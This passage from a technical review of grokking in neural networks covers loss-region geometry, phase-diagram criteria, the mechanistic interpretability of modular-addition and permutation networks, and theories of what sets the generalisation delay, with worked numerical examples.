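Other results show that slingshots are neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. Some of Thilak and colleagues' own networks had slingshots but did not grok. With well-tuned weight decay, their transformer generalised about as well and much sooner, without a clear slingshot. When Notsawo and colleagues limited the size of each gradient, the spikes shrank and generalisation was delayed but still occurred. Thilak et al. (2024) write in *The Slingshot Effect*, the journal version of their 2022 paper, that grokking occurs "predominantly" at the start of slingshots.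 They acknowledge in the 2022 paper that they have no satisfactory theory of the cycle, and suggest that the most important factor may be keeping the weights from growing without limit.

### Two regions that only partly overlap

*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) explains the four classes by the geometry of the loss. Every possible setting of a network's weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The points where the training loss is below a chosen value form the training region, and those where the validation loss is below it form the validation region. On this account, a memorising network ends in the part of the training region that lies outside the validation region. A grokking network enters that part first and later drifts into the overlap between the two regions, while a comprehending network goes to the overlap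 directly. A network can keep drifting after it reaches 100% training accuracy because its loss is still above zero. In one of the paper's runs, the loss continued to fall after that point, from about 0.002 to about 0.0002.

If the overlap depends on which examples are in the training set, changing the split should change the outcome. Tian and colleagues trained a transformer on half of the table for addition modulo 97 and always put a + b and b + a on the same side of the split. Validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repetitions, even though slingshots still appeared. The network grokked with a random split of the same size and the same settings. In a random split, about half of the held-out sums appear in the training set in reverse order, so the training set covers about 75% of the sums in one order or the other, compared with 50% in the new split. The network began to grok once this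 share rose to between 65% and 70%, whether the researchers enlarged the training set or separated more of the pairs.

These runs used no weight decay, which may be why the new split prevented grokking. Notsawo and colleagues describe a dataset that contains each sum in only one order, so no held-out sum has its reverse in the training set. Their networks generalised when trained on half of this dataset with a weight decay of 1.

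To see how the outcome changes with the amount of data, Tian and colleagues drew maps of learning rate against weight decay for tables of x to the power y. They used their own criteria:

| Class | Final training accuracy | Final validation accuracy | Validation accuracy when training accuracy reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | at least 95% | at least 95% | at least 50% |
| Grokking | at least 95% | at least 95% | below 50% |
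| Memorisation | at least 95% | below 95% | not applicable |
| Confusion | below 95% | below 95% | not applicable |

In the main experiment, the modulus stayed at 1997 while the number of values that x and y could take rose from 97 to 1,997. Memorising runs became rarer and then disappeared, while comprehending runs appeared and became more common. No run grokked. With the modulus lowered to 997, grokking appeared with 197, 397 and 597 values but not with 97 or 797. When the modulus changed along with the number of values, grokking also appeared mainly at intermediate sizes. So as the dataset grows, outcomes can shift from memorisation to grokking to comprehension, but in some settings they skip grokking.

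Tian and colleagues suggest that grokking needs enough data to determine the rule but too little to align the two regions. With a modulus of 1997, the regions would already be aligned by the time there was enough data to determine the rule. However, nobody can measure the volume of such regions directly. This experiment infers their alignment from the number of memorising runs, so the alignment is not independent evidence for why that number falls.

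The larger tables also got less training. The number of epochs fell from 150,000 to 2,000, which by their formula and batch size cut the weight updates from 150,000 to about 62,000. To save time, they also assumed that once two consecutive weight decay values ended in confusion, all stronger values would too. The shorter training and this assumption may each explain part of the increase in confusion on larger tables. Shorter training is unlikely to explain the rise in comprehension, since it gives a network less time to succeed.

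### How labels change with thresholds and budgets

Tian and colleagues use the same class names as Liu and colleagues, but the two schemes can classify the same run differently. Suppose that training accuracy passes both 90% and 95% at about step 500, when validation accuracy is 30%, and that validation accuracy passes 95% at step 900. Tian and colleagues would call this grokking, because validation accuracy was below 50% when the network fitted its training data. Liu and colleagues would call it comprehension, because the gap is under 1,000 steps. If validation accuracy were already 55% at step 500 but did not pass 90% until step 9,000, Tian and colleagues would call the run comprehension and Liu and colleagues would call it grokking.

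*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports grokking in under 1,000 steps at learning rates of 0.003 and above, with memorisation and generalisation overlapping. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, those runs count as comprehension rather than grokking.

The limit of 100,000 steps matters even more, because under it even the division run of Power and colleagues counts as memorisation. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), with a weight decay of 0.1, a network learning two tasks at once grokked after about 98,000 steps, and one learning three tasks after about 152,000. The limit would put these two networks in different classes, although both eventually generalised.

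Small validation sets make the thresholds coarse. For the addition map, Liu and colleagues trained on 45 of the 55 sums and held out ten, so accuracy "above 90%" requires all ten to be correct. They use "at least 90%" for a related map, which would allow one mistake in ten. For their MNIST map, they lowered the validation threshold to 60%, so a network that misclassified a third of the digits could still count as having grokked.

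Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, work out how one border moves with the budget. They trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, each for 24,000 updates, with 84 × 90 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Their classes are memorising, grokking, forgetting and non-fitting. When weight decay is weak, their theory places the border between memorising and grokking roughly where

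learning rate × weight decay × number of updates = a constant

At a given weight decay, a network that needs a learning rate of 0.1 to generalise within 24,000 updates needs only 0.05 to generalise within 48,000. Many of the runs on the memorising side would therefore have generalised with more training.

The theory also includes a border that more training does not move. Above a certain weight decay, the features the network needs can never grow strong enough for it to generalise. Pracher and colleagues fitted both curves to the borders they observed, so the good match supports the predicted shapes but does not confirm the theory's internal quantities. A transformer had a similar border between memorising and grokking.

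Ootani's experiments showed that rounding errors alone can decide whether a small transformer generalises, so a map with one run per square may look different when repeated. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) instead reports the share of runs that grokked, which approached 100% at weight decays of 1 and above. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) also reports rates, and limits its conclusions about model size to the training lengths it tested. These rates show how reliable an outcome is, though they still depend on the training budget.

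### Whether these are phases in the physical sense

In physics, ice and water are phases, and a phase transition is a point where some property of a material jumps or abruptly changes slope as temperature or pressure varies. The change is perfectly sharp only in an idealised, infinitely large system. Liu and colleagues borrow these terms and compare embeddings to particles that attract one another and settle into a regular structure, with the decoder as an outside force that can disturb them.

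Their map is a phase diagram mainly in appearance. A delay of 999 steps counts as comprehension and one of 1,000 counts as grokking, but nothing in the network changes abruptly between the two. The critical data fraction is a better candidate for a phase transition, because an ideal network with too few equations cannot find the line however long it trains. But with ten symbols the change happens gradually over a range of training set sizes, and the critical fraction depends on the number of symbols.

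Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, use the term strictly. Their simplest model sorts numbers into two classes, positive and negative, and no example lies within a distance ε of zero. It has one adjustable value, the cut-off b, and it puts every number above b in the positive class. If b is greater than ε, the test error is

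½ × (1 − e^(ε − b))

and once b falls to ε, the error is exactly zero. Just before that moment the error shrinks in proportion to the time remaining. The curve therefore has a kink where it meets zero, which physicists would call a second-order transition with a critical exponent of 1.

This transition need not resemble the well-known grokking curve. Suppose ε is 0.1, the training examples average zero, the smallest positive one is 0.3, and b starts at 1. With no regularisation, b shrinks as e^(−t). At time 1.2, b falls below 0.3 and the model fits all its training data, with a test error of 9%. At time 2.3, b reaches 0.1 and the test error is zero. Test accuracy starts at 70% and never stays at chance, so this run counts as comprehension under the criteria of Tian and colleagues.

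The model does have one border that doesn't depend on how long training runs. Without regularisation, b settles at the average of the training examples. If that average is less than ε from zero, the test error eventually falls to zero; otherwise, some error always remains. With ε = 0.1 and two training examples from each class, drawn from the exponential distribution that Žunkovič and Ilievski use, about 20% of training sets lead to zero test error.

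## What a network builds inside while it learns modular addition

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, then traced that computation back through training. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's weights produce its answers.

The network turns the inputs a and b into embeddings of 128 numbers each. An attention layer combines the two embeddings in proportions that depend on the inputs. Each of 512 hidden units then computes max(x, 0), where x is a weighted sum of the result. The readout gives a score, called a logit, to each of the 113 possible answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. Every update used the whole set, so one epoch was one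 step. With a weight decay of 1, the network fitted its training data early and reached nearly 100% test accuracy after about 10,000 steps.

### Addition by rotation

On a clock face, 10 plus 3 is 1, because adding hours means adding angles. The network adds modulo 113 in much the same way. It represents each number t by the angle wt, where

w = 360° × k / 113

The whole number k is called the frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers go once round the circle in order, and at frequency 2 they go round twice. The embedding contains the cosine and sine of each angle, and the attention layer and hidden units combine them using two trigonometric identities:

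cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

The readout then scores each candidate answer c:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) × cos wc + sin w(a + b) × sin wc

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For each c, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers, so the readout can store them as weights.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At frequency 1 each step round the circle is 51.4°, so 3 lies at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. The cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434 for 3, and −0.223 and −0.975 for 5. The identities give:

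cosine of the sum = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62

sine of the sum = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.78

These are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the angle that represents 1. Repeating the calculation at frequencies 2 and 3 gives these scores:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum of 1 and 2 | Sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
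| **1** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

With any single frequency, the right answer scores highest, but only by 0.38. Two frequencies give a margin of 1.60 and three give 3.50. Part of the increase comes from adding more terms, but the margin per frequency also grows, from 0.38 to 0.80 to 1.17. This is because wrong answers that score high at one frequency score lower at another, while the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

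With a larger modulus, some wrong answers score much closer to the right one. Modulo 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost the same as the right answer. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so its total for the two frequencies is near zero, compared with 2 for the right answer. An answer that is wrong by 16 still totals 1.96 on the same pair, so a third frequency is useful. The network used five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, which differed from run to run.

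### Finding the waves and removing them

Much of the evidence for this algorithm is correlational. When Nanda and colleagues broke the embeddings down into waves of different frequencies, only six frequencies were noticeably present, and later parts of the network used five of them. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the unit's activity. A sum of five cosines of the form cos w(a + b − c) explained 95% of the variation in the final scores.

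They also found that the multiplication takes place in two of the four parts of the attention layer, called heads. In these two heads, the weight placed on a varies roughly as a wave in a minus the same wave in b. Each head multiplies this weight by the content of the embeddings, which also consists of waves, and this gives products such as cos wa × cos wb. The other two heads mostly amplify the embeddings.

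Such patterns could exist without affecting the answers, so researchers test them with ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network's computation and measuring the effect. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. In the hidden layer, the readout uses ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only the activity along those directions halved the loss, while removing that activity raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

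These tests give causal evidence that the trained network depends on these waves, but weaker evidence about how it computes them, because a network that produced the same waves differently could pass the same tests.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues repeated the ablation at each checkpoint saved during training. They wrote the network's scores as a sum of waves in a and b, deleted some of the waves, and measured the loss again in two ways.

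Restricted loss is the network's loss after everything is removed from its output except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. If it falls, the trigonometric solution has become better at producing right answers by itself, whether or not the full network gives those answers yet.

Nanda and colleagues measured excluded loss, which is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. If excluded loss is low, the network can answer those pairs without the trigonometric solution, so it must have memorised them. If excluded loss rises while ordinary training loss stays low, the network has come to rely on the trigonometric solution even for pairs it had already memorised. This reading assumes that memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so that deleting the five key ones does them little harm.

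Together the two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

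For about 8,000 steps, the network was building the solution it would later use on new pairs, but the ordinary loss curves showed almost no sign of this. Accuracy calculated from the key frequencies alone also rose before the full network's accuracy. The general solution had been in place for a while when test accuracy jumped.

Test accuracy can stay low during this period because the memorised answers interfere. Suppose that for some held-out pair the trigonometric solution scores the right answer 3 and every other answer at most 1. If leftover memorisation adds anything between −5 and 5 to each score, a wrong answer will often score highest. Once the interference has shrunk to between −0.5 and 0.5, the right answer scores at least 2.5 and the others at most 1.5, so the right answer always scores highest. Accuracy can therefore rise suddenly even though the trigonometric solution grows steadily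 and the memorisation decays steadily.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. The sum of the squared weights fell during circuit formation and fell faster during cleanup, which is expected if the general solution needs smaller weights than memorisation, an idea that later work on circuit efficiency develops. That timing is only a correlation, but they also trained a network without weight decay. It did not grok and its excluded loss did not rise, so the trigonometric solution apparently never formed. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. These results do not apply to every set-up, since the division network of Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay.

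The name "cleanup" is slightly misleading. Restricted loss, which already leaves out most of the memorised component, kept falling after step 9,400, so the general solution was still improving while the memorised one disappeared. The boundary between the two phases is where test loss begins to drop, and construction continues past it.

The same three phases appeared in the four other runs. Memorisation ended at about step 1,400 in all of them, but the later phases came at different times. When the training set contained at least 60% of the pairs, the network generalised without a delay and still learned the trigonometric algorithm, so the algorithm does not depend on grokking.

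### The clock and the pizza

The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a function of a by a function of b, and the attention layer does this by varying how much weight it gives each input. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention always gave both inputs equal weight. Both learned addition modulo 59 and had circles in their embeddings. The paper called the algorithm found by Nanda and colleagues the Clock and argued that the network with fixed attention used a different one, the Pizza.

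Equal weighting amounts to averaging the two embeddings, so the hidden layer receives the midpoint between two points on a circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region nearest that line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza. To find the right line, the network needs only absolute values, which a pair of hidden units can supply. The resulting score is approximately

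|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The first makes the network's confidence depend on how far apart the inputs are. In the example modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all give 1. At frequency 1, the first factor multiplies their scores by 1, 0.62 and 0.22. When two inputs lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. Using several circles compensates for this, because inputs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the Pizza network's embeddings, the network answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

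The score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the network with fixed attention, but mostly did not in the ordinary transformer. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

Networks trained with a mix of fixed and ordinary attention tended towards the Pizza when the share of ordinary attention was low and towards the Clock when it was high. Wider networks needed a higher share to favour the Clock. Some networks may combine the two, using different circles in different ways.

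Many of their networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that counted as circular, and among networks with two to four layers only 6% to 12% did. Some embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. However, the test for circularity is strict. The four main directions of the embeddings must be, on average, at least 99.5% pure waves, so a network that mixes several frequencies in one direction can fail the test and still compute with waves. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with weight decay and found some version of the trigonometric algorithm in every one that generalised, including those with two layers.

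Two papers from 2025 dispute how different the Clock and the Pizza are. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine a whole number from 0 to 14. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but waves can narrow down the answer in a similar way. A wave of frequency 15 repeats about every 3.93 numbers, so a hidden unit that responds strongly to an input *a* also responds strongly to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share.

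In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) grouped all the hidden units that contribute to a given feature and compared the shapes formed by each group's activity across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that networks with fixed attention and those with trainable attention implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations.

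This makes it doubtful that the Clock and the Pizza are fundamentally separate solutions, but the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the scores remain. Two networks can share a general strategy and still make errors on different pairs when parts of them are removed. Whether they use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how narrowly "algorithm" is defined.

### What a network does with reorderings

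Researchers also disagreed about harder tables, including Power and colleagues' table for combining the 120 reorderings of five objects. The order of the inputs matters in that table, so rotations around a circle are not enough.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network assigns a matrix, rather than an angle, to each reordering, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. To score a candidate c, the network multiplies this combined matrix by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries. The sum is largest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the sum is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

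Two sets of matrices, one of single numbers and one of 4 × 4 matrices, explained 85% of the variation in their main network's scores. When they removed the part of the hidden activity that matched the 4 × 4 matrix of the combined reordering, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. They also adapted restricted and excluded loss to this table and again saw memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, with some overlap between the phases. Networks trained on seven different tables appeared to follow the same general method, but the number and choice of matrices varied with the random starting weights.

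Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. In their account, the network runs many simple tests of where objects end up. Suppose a hidden unit helps to test whether the combined reordering moves the object in position 1 to position 5. The first reordering moves that object to some intermediate position, and the unit receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on that position. The second reordering moves the object in some position to position 5, and the unit receives the value for that position with the opposite sign. The two values add up to zero only when the positions match.

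If the object goes to position 3 but the second reordering takes position 2 to position 5, the unit receives 0 − 2 = −2. Since max(x, 0) turns −2 into 0, the unit's output is the same as for a match, but a partner unit with all the signs reversed outputs 2, which distinguishes the two cases. There are 25 combinations of starting and final position, and together they identify all 120 reorderings. The set of reorderings that share one of these combinations is an example of a coset.

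Stander and colleagues found almost no sign that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits cosets just as well, because a unit that responds to cosets also looks concentrated on a few sets of matrices. On their account, only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, so replacing max(x, 0) with |x| in a trained network should do no harm. When they tried this, accuracy remained at 100% and the loss fell.

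In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts describe individual units correctly but neither explains how the units combine. They found that the matrices simply reorder the vectors in a small set. For the reorderings of five objects, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Units built from these vectors match both the matrix and coset patterns.

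They tested this explanation by turning it into a proof. A computer can always find a network's accuracy by trying every input, but a good explanation should allow a faster calculation that still guarantees a minimum accuracy. For 45 of 100 networks, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy, and the calculation took about a third as long as trying every input. For roughly half the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of these turned out to depart from the proposed structure. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network.

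A failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, since the bounds may be too loose. But Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where the coset explanation could not be true, and the effects were in the same direction. An ablation that turns out as predicted can therefore rule out some rival explanations without establishing the explanation behind the prediction. The 2024 work narrows the disagreement considerably, although the researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined.

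### Measures that depend on knowing the solution

Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss only after they had worked out the algorithm and read the five key frequencies from the finished network. They also tried a version of excluded loss that removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest result. The curves looked similar, so researchers don't need to know the frequencies beforehand, although they still need to know that the solution consists of waves in a + b.

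That knowledge does not carry over even to multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the analysis to this task, cites an earlier report that transformers trained on multiplication use all frequencies, with no clear sparse structure. One would expect this if the network multiplies by adding exponents, because a wave that is regular in the exponents looks irregular when plotted against the numbers themselves. A restricted loss designed for addition could therefore miss an orderly solution.

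Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to small networks and one task, took much manual work, and cannot be used to predict when test accuracy will rise. Such complete accounts have come from tiny networks, where researchers can check every input, and Ootani considers reading every weight in a network of 50 million parameters impractical. Other researchers have since looked for measures that need no known algorithm. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) instead calculate from the table, before training, which features a network will need, but their method is undefined for tasks without algebraic structure.

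## What sets the length of the delay

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer that fitted its training data by step 1,400 and then took about 8,000 more steps to build a general solution. One explanation for such delays is that the weights start too large and have to shrink.

### Weights that start too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, measured how loss depends on the norm of a network's weights. They held the norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step, trained until the loss settled, and repeated this for many norms. Plotted against norm, training loss was L-shaped, high at small norms and near zero above a certain norm. Test loss was U-shaped, lowest at an intermediate norm.

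If a network's weights start with a norm above the one where test loss is low, the network can fit its training data without moving them far. The training loss is then almost flat around those weights, so only weight decay still moves them, slowly, towards the lower norm. Tian and colleagues' two low-loss regions give a similar picture in many dimensions.

In one experiment, a small network learned to copy another network of the same design from 100 examples. When its starting weights were half the standard size, it generalised quickly whatever the weight decay. When they were twice the standard size, it never generalised without decay, but it generalised late with a decay of 0.03 and much sooner with a decay of 1. The time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it.

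Simple arithmetic gives the same proportion. If nothing else moves the weights, each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Shrinking them by a factor of k therefore takes about this many steps:

t = ln k / (ηλ)

At a learning rate of 0.001:

| Weight decay | Steps to halve the weights | Steps to shrink them tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 2,300 |
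| 0.1 | 6,900 | 23,000 |
| 0.01 | 69,000 | 230,000 |

The starting size of the weights affects the delay much less than the strength of the weight decay does. Weights that start a hundred times too large take only twice as long to shrink to the right size as weights that start ten times too large.

Networks trained on arithmetic tables grok even with standard starting weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute this to how the network represents the numbers. A network adding modulo p must store about p² separate answers if its embeddings are jumbled, but only has to distinguish about p cases if they are orderly. The best weight norm therefore falls as the embeddings become orderly, and weights that suited the jumbled embeddings become too large. In their runs, the norm rose well above its starting value during memorisation and fell below it as the network generalised. Holding the norm at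 a small value nearly removed the delay.

One of their own results fits less well. They trained a network to predict a property of molecules from 200 examples, with starting weights three times the standard size and no weight decay, and its test loss still dropped sharply at around step 10,000. They infer that something else in training was acting as a regulariser.

### A proof for ridge regression

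The delay that Xu and colleagues proved for ridge regression comes from directions that the training data do not constrain. Suppose the label always equals the first of two features, and the only training example has features 1 and 0. The weights start at 0 and 1, and the learning rate and weight decay are both 0.01. The error in the first weight shrinks tenfold in about 230 steps. The second weight has no effect on the training loss, so only weight decay shrinks it, and a tenfold reduction takes 23,000 steps. After those first 230 steps, the model still predicts nearly 2 for a new example with features 1 and 1, whose label is 1.

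For n examples and m random features, Xu and colleagues derived two bounds. Training loss falls below a threshold c for good by step t₁, and test loss stays above c until at least step t₂:

t₁ ≤ n ln(14mν²/c) / (2ηs)

t₂ ≥ ln[(m − n)ν² / (8mc)] / (2.02ηλ)

Here ν² is the variance of the starting weights, and s measures how much the training data vary in their weakest direction. In the standard simulation, with 100 examples, 1,000 features, a variance of 1, a learning rate of 1, a decay of 0.0001 and a threshold of 0.01, the bounds are roughly 1,500 and 12,000 steps. Cutting the decay tenfold raises the second bound to about 120,000 steps and leaves the first unchanged. The measured times varied with each setting much as the bounds predict.

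However, the simulation's test for generalisation is easy to pass. Its labels have a mean square of only 0.001, so a model that always predicts zero would meet the threshold of 0.01. Xu and colleagues also found similar trends in a two-layer neural network, but the function it had to learn was zero everywhere. In both cases, a model can succeed just by shrinking its weights.

The proof assumes noiseless labels produced by a linear rule, enough examples, many more features than examples, large random starting weights and weak weight decay. The method of proof fails with noisy labels, because decay weak enough to cause a long delay may prevent generalisation entirely. The features also stay fixed, so the proof doesn't cover networks that generalise by learning new ones. The model slowly approaches a solution close to the one that gradient descent would reach from zero weights without decay,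 so the delay is the time needed to remove the effect of the random starting weights.

### The norm-separation law

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* extends the shrinking argument to transformers:

delay ≈ ln(squared norm at memorisation / squared norm after generalisation) / rate of shrinking

The rate should be about ηλ per step. The paper tests the law on 293 runs, most of them with a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. In ten runs with a modulus of 97, the predicted delay averaged 1,251 steps and the measured delay averaged 1,000. Across seven moduli, predicted and measured delays had a correlation of 0.91.

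Changes in weight decay also had roughly the predicted effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 brought the average step of generalisation down from 12,700 to 2,100. After adjustment for the measured norms, the delay multiplied by the decay should have been constant, but it fell by about 30%. The learning rate fits much worse:

| Learning rate | Average step of generalisation | Step × learning rate |
|---|---|---|
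| 0.002 | 840 | 1.68 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1.76 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2.64 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 7.14 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 10.04 |

The last column should be nearly constant, but cutting the learning rate η from 0.001 to 0.0001 made generalisation take 57 times as long, rather than the expected ten. The paper counts these runs as confirmation because a straight-line fit of the time to generalise against 1/η explains 92% of the variation. However, that line gives a negative time at a learning rate of 0.002.

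Multiplication also fits poorly. With a modulus of 97, the delay for multiplication was about 3.5 times as long as the delay for addition. The paper attributes this to a larger ratio of norms, but the logarithm of that ratio was only about a fifth larger for multiplication than for addition.

The weights also shrank more slowly than they would have under weight decay alone, not 41% faster as the paper describes. The squared norm fell by about 0.0014 per step, but decay that shrinks the weights by 0.001 per step shrinks their squares by about 0.002. The slower rate would be expected if the training loss was still pushing the weights up.

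That push conflicts with the law's assumption that the slope of the training loss is zero once a network has memorised the training data. The law also assumes that the network behaves like a linear model near a perfect fit. The paper's sufficient condition for this calls for a width well above 2,000, but the transformer's width was 128. The optimiser must also memorise the data before decay takes over. Plain gradient descent failed to do so at the main settings, where decay drove the weights almost to zero. The memorising solution must also have a larger norm than the general one. On a task where the label depended on three hidden bits of the input, the norm rose and none of the 15 runs showed a delay, as the law predicts.

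Forecasts made with the formula at the moment of memorisation had an average error of 35%. That is accurate enough to help plan a run with familiar settings, but the learning-rate results suggest that the formula will not work for very different settings.

### Grokking while the weights grow

Networks can also grok while the norm of their weights rises. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, saw this in a two-layer network learning addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. They propose that the network first fits its training data lazily, by recombining the features it started with, and generalises later, once it has learned better features.

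Multiplying a network's output by a constant α controls how lazy the network is. If α is 100, the unscaled output has to change by only 0.01 to change the scaled output by 1. The network can then fit the data with tiny changes to its weights, so its features hardly change.

In the main example, a network learns a purely quadratic function, but its starting features suit linear functions better. At first it fits the training examples partly with a linear function, which raises test loss. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, its weights line up with the one direction of the input that matters, and test loss falls. With D inputs, the number of examples needed grows as D² for a lazy network, which keeps its starting features, but only as D for one that learns new features. A delay can occur when the number of examples is between these two amounts, too few for the starting features to work well but enough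 for the network to learn better ones.

Kumar and colleagues repeated two of the *Omnigrok* experiments, on MNIST and on copying another network, keeping the enlarged starting weights and reducing only the output scale. The delay gradually disappeared. It also disappeared in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. This is strong evidence that large starting weights matter because they make a network lazy, rather than because a large norm is harmful in itself. *Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from simpler models and lists other remedies, such as scaling up the targets or scaling down the inputs.

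When Kumar and colleagues changed the output scale α, they also divided the learning rate by α² to keep early training comparable, so the effect of the scale is not perfectly isolated. Their account does not predict how many steps the delay lasts, and they say the role of Adam and similar optimisers is poorly understood.

Weight decay can still move a network out of the lazy regime. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) analysed networks with large starting weights and weak decay. Training first leads these networks to an overfitting solution, and decay later corrects it in a sharp transition. Xu and colleagues object that the analysis does not prove that the network generalises, because it shows convergence only to a point that meets the standard conditions for an optimum, and such a point need not be the best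 solution.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, connect the two explanations. In their analysis, training first converges quickly to the lazy solution. It then drifts slowly among the solutions that fit the data, towards those with a smaller norm, which leads to the rich solution. When weight decay is weak but present, shrinking weights and the move from lazy to rich training can therefore be the same process. Without weight decay, the move tends to come much later and less sharply.

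### When rounding errors stop training

Without weight decay, some networks never generalise, however long they train. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traced many of these failures to rounding errors in softmax, which turns a network's logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one's logit is higher by 17. The smaller exponential is then e⁻¹⁷, or about 0.00000004, times the larger one. Computers usually store numbers to about seven significant digits, so adding this ratio to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed probability of the right answer is therefore 1, the loss is zero, and the right answer's logit gets no further correction. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

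Logits grow this large because a network that already answers every training example correctly can lower its loss just by scaling them up. Doubling logits of 2 and 0 to 4 and 0, for example, cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 without changing the answer. In networks without weight decay, the updates soon pointed mostly in the direction that scales up the logits, and in the output layers their cosine similarity with it reached 0.9. Most of each update therefore raised the network's confidence, and little of it changed how the network computed its answers. On this account, growing confidence causes the delay, and softmax collapse can then end training before the delay is over.

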